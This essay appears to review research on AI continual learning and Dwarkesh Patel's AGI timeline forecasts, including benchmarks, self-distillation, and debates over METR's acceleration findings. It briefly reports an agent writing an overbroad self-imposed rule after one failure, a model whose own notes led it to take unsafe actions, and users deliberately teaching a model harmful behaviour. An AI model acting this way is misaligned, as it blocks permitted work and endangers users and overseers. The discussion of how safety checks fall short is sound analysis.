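The game logs also show two ways a lesson can fall short. In a game about combining gems, one agent saw a single combination fail and wrote a rule against trying whole classes of combinations. In another game, an agent knew which guests could not go in which rooms, but it filled the rooms one by one until the last guest had nowhere safe to go. Knowing the rules had not taught it to plan ahead. It then noted that it should keep some rooms free and changed its approach, so part of what looked like a skill turned out to be another rule.

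*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work, with 120 professional tasks of five levels each. The levels build on one another, and agents may carry notes from task to task. In one task, an engineer must maintain an old chip design, from finding the relevant bug fixes to telling customers about faults. Across 17 combinations of model and software, feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished 28 of the 120 tasks.

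The benchmark's results are weaker evidence about learning than its name suggests. Part of the gain comes from having a second try. The benchmark also had no comparison run in which agents lost their notes between tasks, so nobody can tell how much the notes contributed. The grading is strict too. To pass a level, an agent must satisfy every item on a list that averages 27 items, and an agent that fails one level forfeits all the later ones.

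### Changing the text or changing the weights

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* describes a system that can change both its prompt and its weights. Knowledge that can be stated tends to end up in the prompt, and knowledge of how to do things in the weights, as one might expect if notes work well for rules but skills need practice.

Models often learn faster from text than from reinforcement learning. In one study, having models reflect on their failures and rewrite their own prompts beat a common form of reinforcement learning by an average of 6% across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

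In a July 2026 comparison, researchers turned standard benchmarks into sequences in which new subjects arrived, facts went out of date and agents built up a history of their own actions. Methods that changed only the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on future tasks. Compressing the context reduced computation but did not make models much better at learning new tasks.

Methods that changed the weights had different weaknesses. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate chosen outputs, accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model trained with a variant of distillation learned three skills in turn without the severe forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning caused. RL during use handled changed facts best, but noisy rewards could disrupt it. The reward for Patel's clip-finding model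 would be very noisy, because it would depend on how an audience reacted to each clip.

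## Does the lack of on-the-job learning put AGI years away?

Patel used the saxophone analogy to support a forecast. In June 2025 he was disagreeing with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers who had been guests on his podcast. Bricken had said that even if AI progress stopped completely, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away in that case. His argument runs as follows:

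1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Models cannot do this from one session to the next, so they can handle many parts of a job without being able to hold the job.
3. More training data about those tasks would leave this weakness in place.
4. Nobody has an obvious way to add continual learning to language models, so a solution within a few years seems unlikely.

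*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* illustrates the third step with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own, and building a training program for each task would not be worthwhile.

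### The dates

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He had no method in mind for achieving this, but he thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 had just come out seven years earlier.

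He also thought AGI would come either this decade or much later. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train the leading models more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. That pace cannot continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chip production, electricity and the share of the economy that can go to training. Progress would then depend on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones. The chance of AGI each year would therefore drop, and the world might look fairly normal into the 2040s.

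Patel expected the value of AI to jump if somebody solved continual learning. Copies of a model could work in every job and pool what they learned, whereas a person learns one job at a time. He thought such a system might become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in his comment on the essay that this would take longer if learning efficiently from little experience needed a lot of computing power.

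By December 2025 Patel expected a less sudden change. He predicted that AI companies would release partial versions of on-the-job learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected competitors to quickly imitate the first company to make progress. He also expected diminishing returns, because the millionth copy of a model working as a consultant would rarely come across anything important that the other copies hadn't.

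### Can AI transform the economy without it?

Zvi rejected the first step as a claim about the whole economy. He argued that even models stuck at their mid-2025 level would transform the economy, because companies would gradually reorganize work around what the models do well. He was inclined to bet that AI would both handle taxes and learn on the job earlier than Patel predicted. Greenblatt agreed with Patel that AI would not automate most white-collar work without further progress, but he thought the bottleneck for most useful tasks was something other than on-the-job learning. In software, models were failing at jobs that take a person three hours, usually because they got confused or planned badly.

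Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that existing training methods and in-context learning were enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, without models that learned on the job. Patel compares AI companies' revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, and in December 2025 he put that revenue about four orders of magnitude lower.

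Amodei and Patel explain the gap differently. Amodei says that large companies take time to adopt even a good product, because lawyers and security teams have to approve it and managers have to roll it out to thousands of staff. Patel calls this an excuse, since companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee is a riskier choice than another copy of a proven model. Both explanations probably account for some of the gap. Anthropic's growth shows that AI can be worth a great deal without continual learning, but Patel's claim was about replacing whole jobs. Nobody can check his 25% figure directly, because it assumed that AI progress would stop, which did not happen.

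### Getting a week's work into the weights

In June 2026 Patel described how continual learning might work by the end of 2027. A model works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer trains what the model learned that week into its weights. One way to do this is on-policy self-distillation, which turns one model into both teacher and student:

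1. The model works through a long session until it has learned what the job requires. With that session in its context window, it serves as the teacher.
2. A copy with the same weights but without the session serves as the student. It attempts a real task, producing its answer token by token.
3. At each token, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the possible next tokens.
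4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. With enough training, the student should work as if it remembered the session.

In Patel's essay-writing example, the teacher would be the model that had seen his rewritten paragraphs, and the student would be a fresh copy drafting in its usual style.

A simpler method would train the model to reproduce the whole transcript of the session. Patel objects that people do not get better at their jobs by memorizing every day word for word. Self-distillation should change only what affects the work, which also limits forgetting. It works less well when the student makes an early mistake, because the teacher then has to judge the rest of an answer it would never have started. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards.

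*What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this family of methods as effective for moving skills from the context window into the weights, but expresses doubt that developers can use them for every session. A weekly thumbs up also gives very little information about which parts of the week went well. If the model had developed a bad habit that its user didn't notice, training would preserve it.

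"Dreaming" would add practice in a simulation of the user's work, but would take a lot of computing power. As a precedent, Patel cites EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. It plays dozens of simulated games for every real step. Patel admits that an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, and have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from real experience.

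Cursor's autocomplete model already learns continually in a literal sense, but it learns the same thing from all its users. Patel wants a model that learns one thing from his podcast and something else from a law firm.

Cost may determine who first gets a model that learns on the job. In August 2026 Patel estimated that a provider needs to run more than 2,400 conversations at once on the same weights to use its chips efficiently. A large company could generate that much traffic for its own version of a model, but a single user with their own version might need over 100 times as much computing power per answer. This problem largely disappears if small add-ons to a shared set of weights can hold what the model learns. Otherwise, small businesses, such as a podcast with a few employees, will be among the last customers.

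### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on checks between the end of training and a model's release. Patel argued in August that these checks would not be enough if developers updated the weights every day from millions of sessions. He suggested monthly or quarterly inspections instead, and warned against fixing safety rules in law before anyone knows what the technology will look like. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi had raised the same problem at Davos in January, saying that earlier safety tests might stop being valid.

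Developers would also need new ways to keep a model well behaved. According to Patel, almost all current methods are designed for models with fixed weights, and he knew of little research on keeping a model safe through constant updates. Users might deliberately teach the model something harmful that would then spread to everyone else. Companies would also be under pressure to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it in June 2026. If models learned continually, a competitor's model could spend those months learning from real users.

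Regular inspections make sense even before weights start changing. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, a model's own notes led it to take unsafe actions without any change to its weights, and a check before release can miss that too. Patel's advice to delay regulation follows less clearly, since a law could require repeated inspections from the start.

### Could AI invent the missing ability?

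Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with much of Patel's original essay but put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer and then take over AI research, so that an invention that had seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would come within months. *AI 2027* describes developers fine-tuning a model every week, and later every day, before AI finds a more elegant method.

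In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find the algorithm behind general intelligence, which people had sought for most of a century. He also pointed again to AI companies' spending, arguing that a company about to automate AI research would not need to teach models to make consultants' slides.

In November 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported evidence about research speed, which Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes. After studying internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending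 on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers cannot check much of this. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress.

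Patel's estimate of 5 to 10 years from December 2025 leaves 4 to 9 years from now. If research on continual learning went twice as fast from here on, the remaining time would shrink to roughly 2 to 4.5 years, and the early end would match Kokotajlo's date. At 1.4 times the old pace, the range would run from roughly late 2029 to 2033. But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, and learning an unfamiliar job is not a well-defined task.

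Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that AI may soon outperform people at AI research, but that going from there to expertise in every field might require data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that step. Nathan Lambert, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind experiments. He thinks this will make research much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

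Patel nevertheless now accepts something close to Kokotajlo's argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

He changed his mind largely because of AI's results in mathematics, where it had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He concedes that current systems have shown little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. But he thinks AI research suits them even better than mathematics does, because companies want methods that make models smarter and care little about the theory. This weakens his December reply, since a system can evidently make major discoveries without learning the way a child does.

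Patel still makes the complaint behind the saxophone analogy. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now expects, however, that automated researchers will make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and will produce models that learn as people do.

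One critic objected that researchers first have to define a measure of success that a model cannot exploit. Patel suggested several, including how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. This would measure sample efficiency fairly well, but a game can be restarted, and Patel argued in June that much real work cannot. For his new forecast to hold, a learning method developed on games and similar tasks must also work on jobs that cannot be restarted.

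Other forecasters still disagree widely. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. His opponent in that debate, Ege Erdil, puts it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

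### Which forecasts have come due?

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken | Reliable computer use, including taxes | 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Douglas | A satisfying solution to continual learning | By January 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Patel | Partial versions of continual learning | December 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Patel | Models that learn from each week's work | June 2026 | End of 2027 |
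| Patel | A small business's taxes, at even odds | June 2025 | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Continual learning, at even odds | June 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Amodei | An AI equal to a video editor six months into the job, at roughly even odds | February 2026 | February 2027 to February 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | November 2026 | 2030 |
| Patel | Learning any white-collar job as a person does, at even odds | June 2025 | 2032 |

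Douglas's forecast about continual learning looks wrong with less than four weeks left, although people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying". In August, Patel was still writing about continual learning as something in the future, and he made his remark about the video editor less than two weeks ago.

Patel's own prediction for 2026 is harder to score. He expected companies to release something that they called continual learning and that counted as progress towards it. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature works only on notes, and Patel does not accept notes as a way to build skills. Cursor's model does change its weights, but it already did so in June, when Patel called it too narrow.

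The forecast about computer use, in which a model operates a computer through the screen as a person would, also looks too early. Amodei said in February that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark for such tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. Yet in June Patel was still asking why computer use had progressed so much more slowly than coding, and gave filing taxes as one of his examples. He has since used agents in his own production work. A paid sponsor message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes an agent that starts when his human editor posts a rough cut, opens an interview transcript on its own computer, and matches Patel's notes to the exact moments they refer to.
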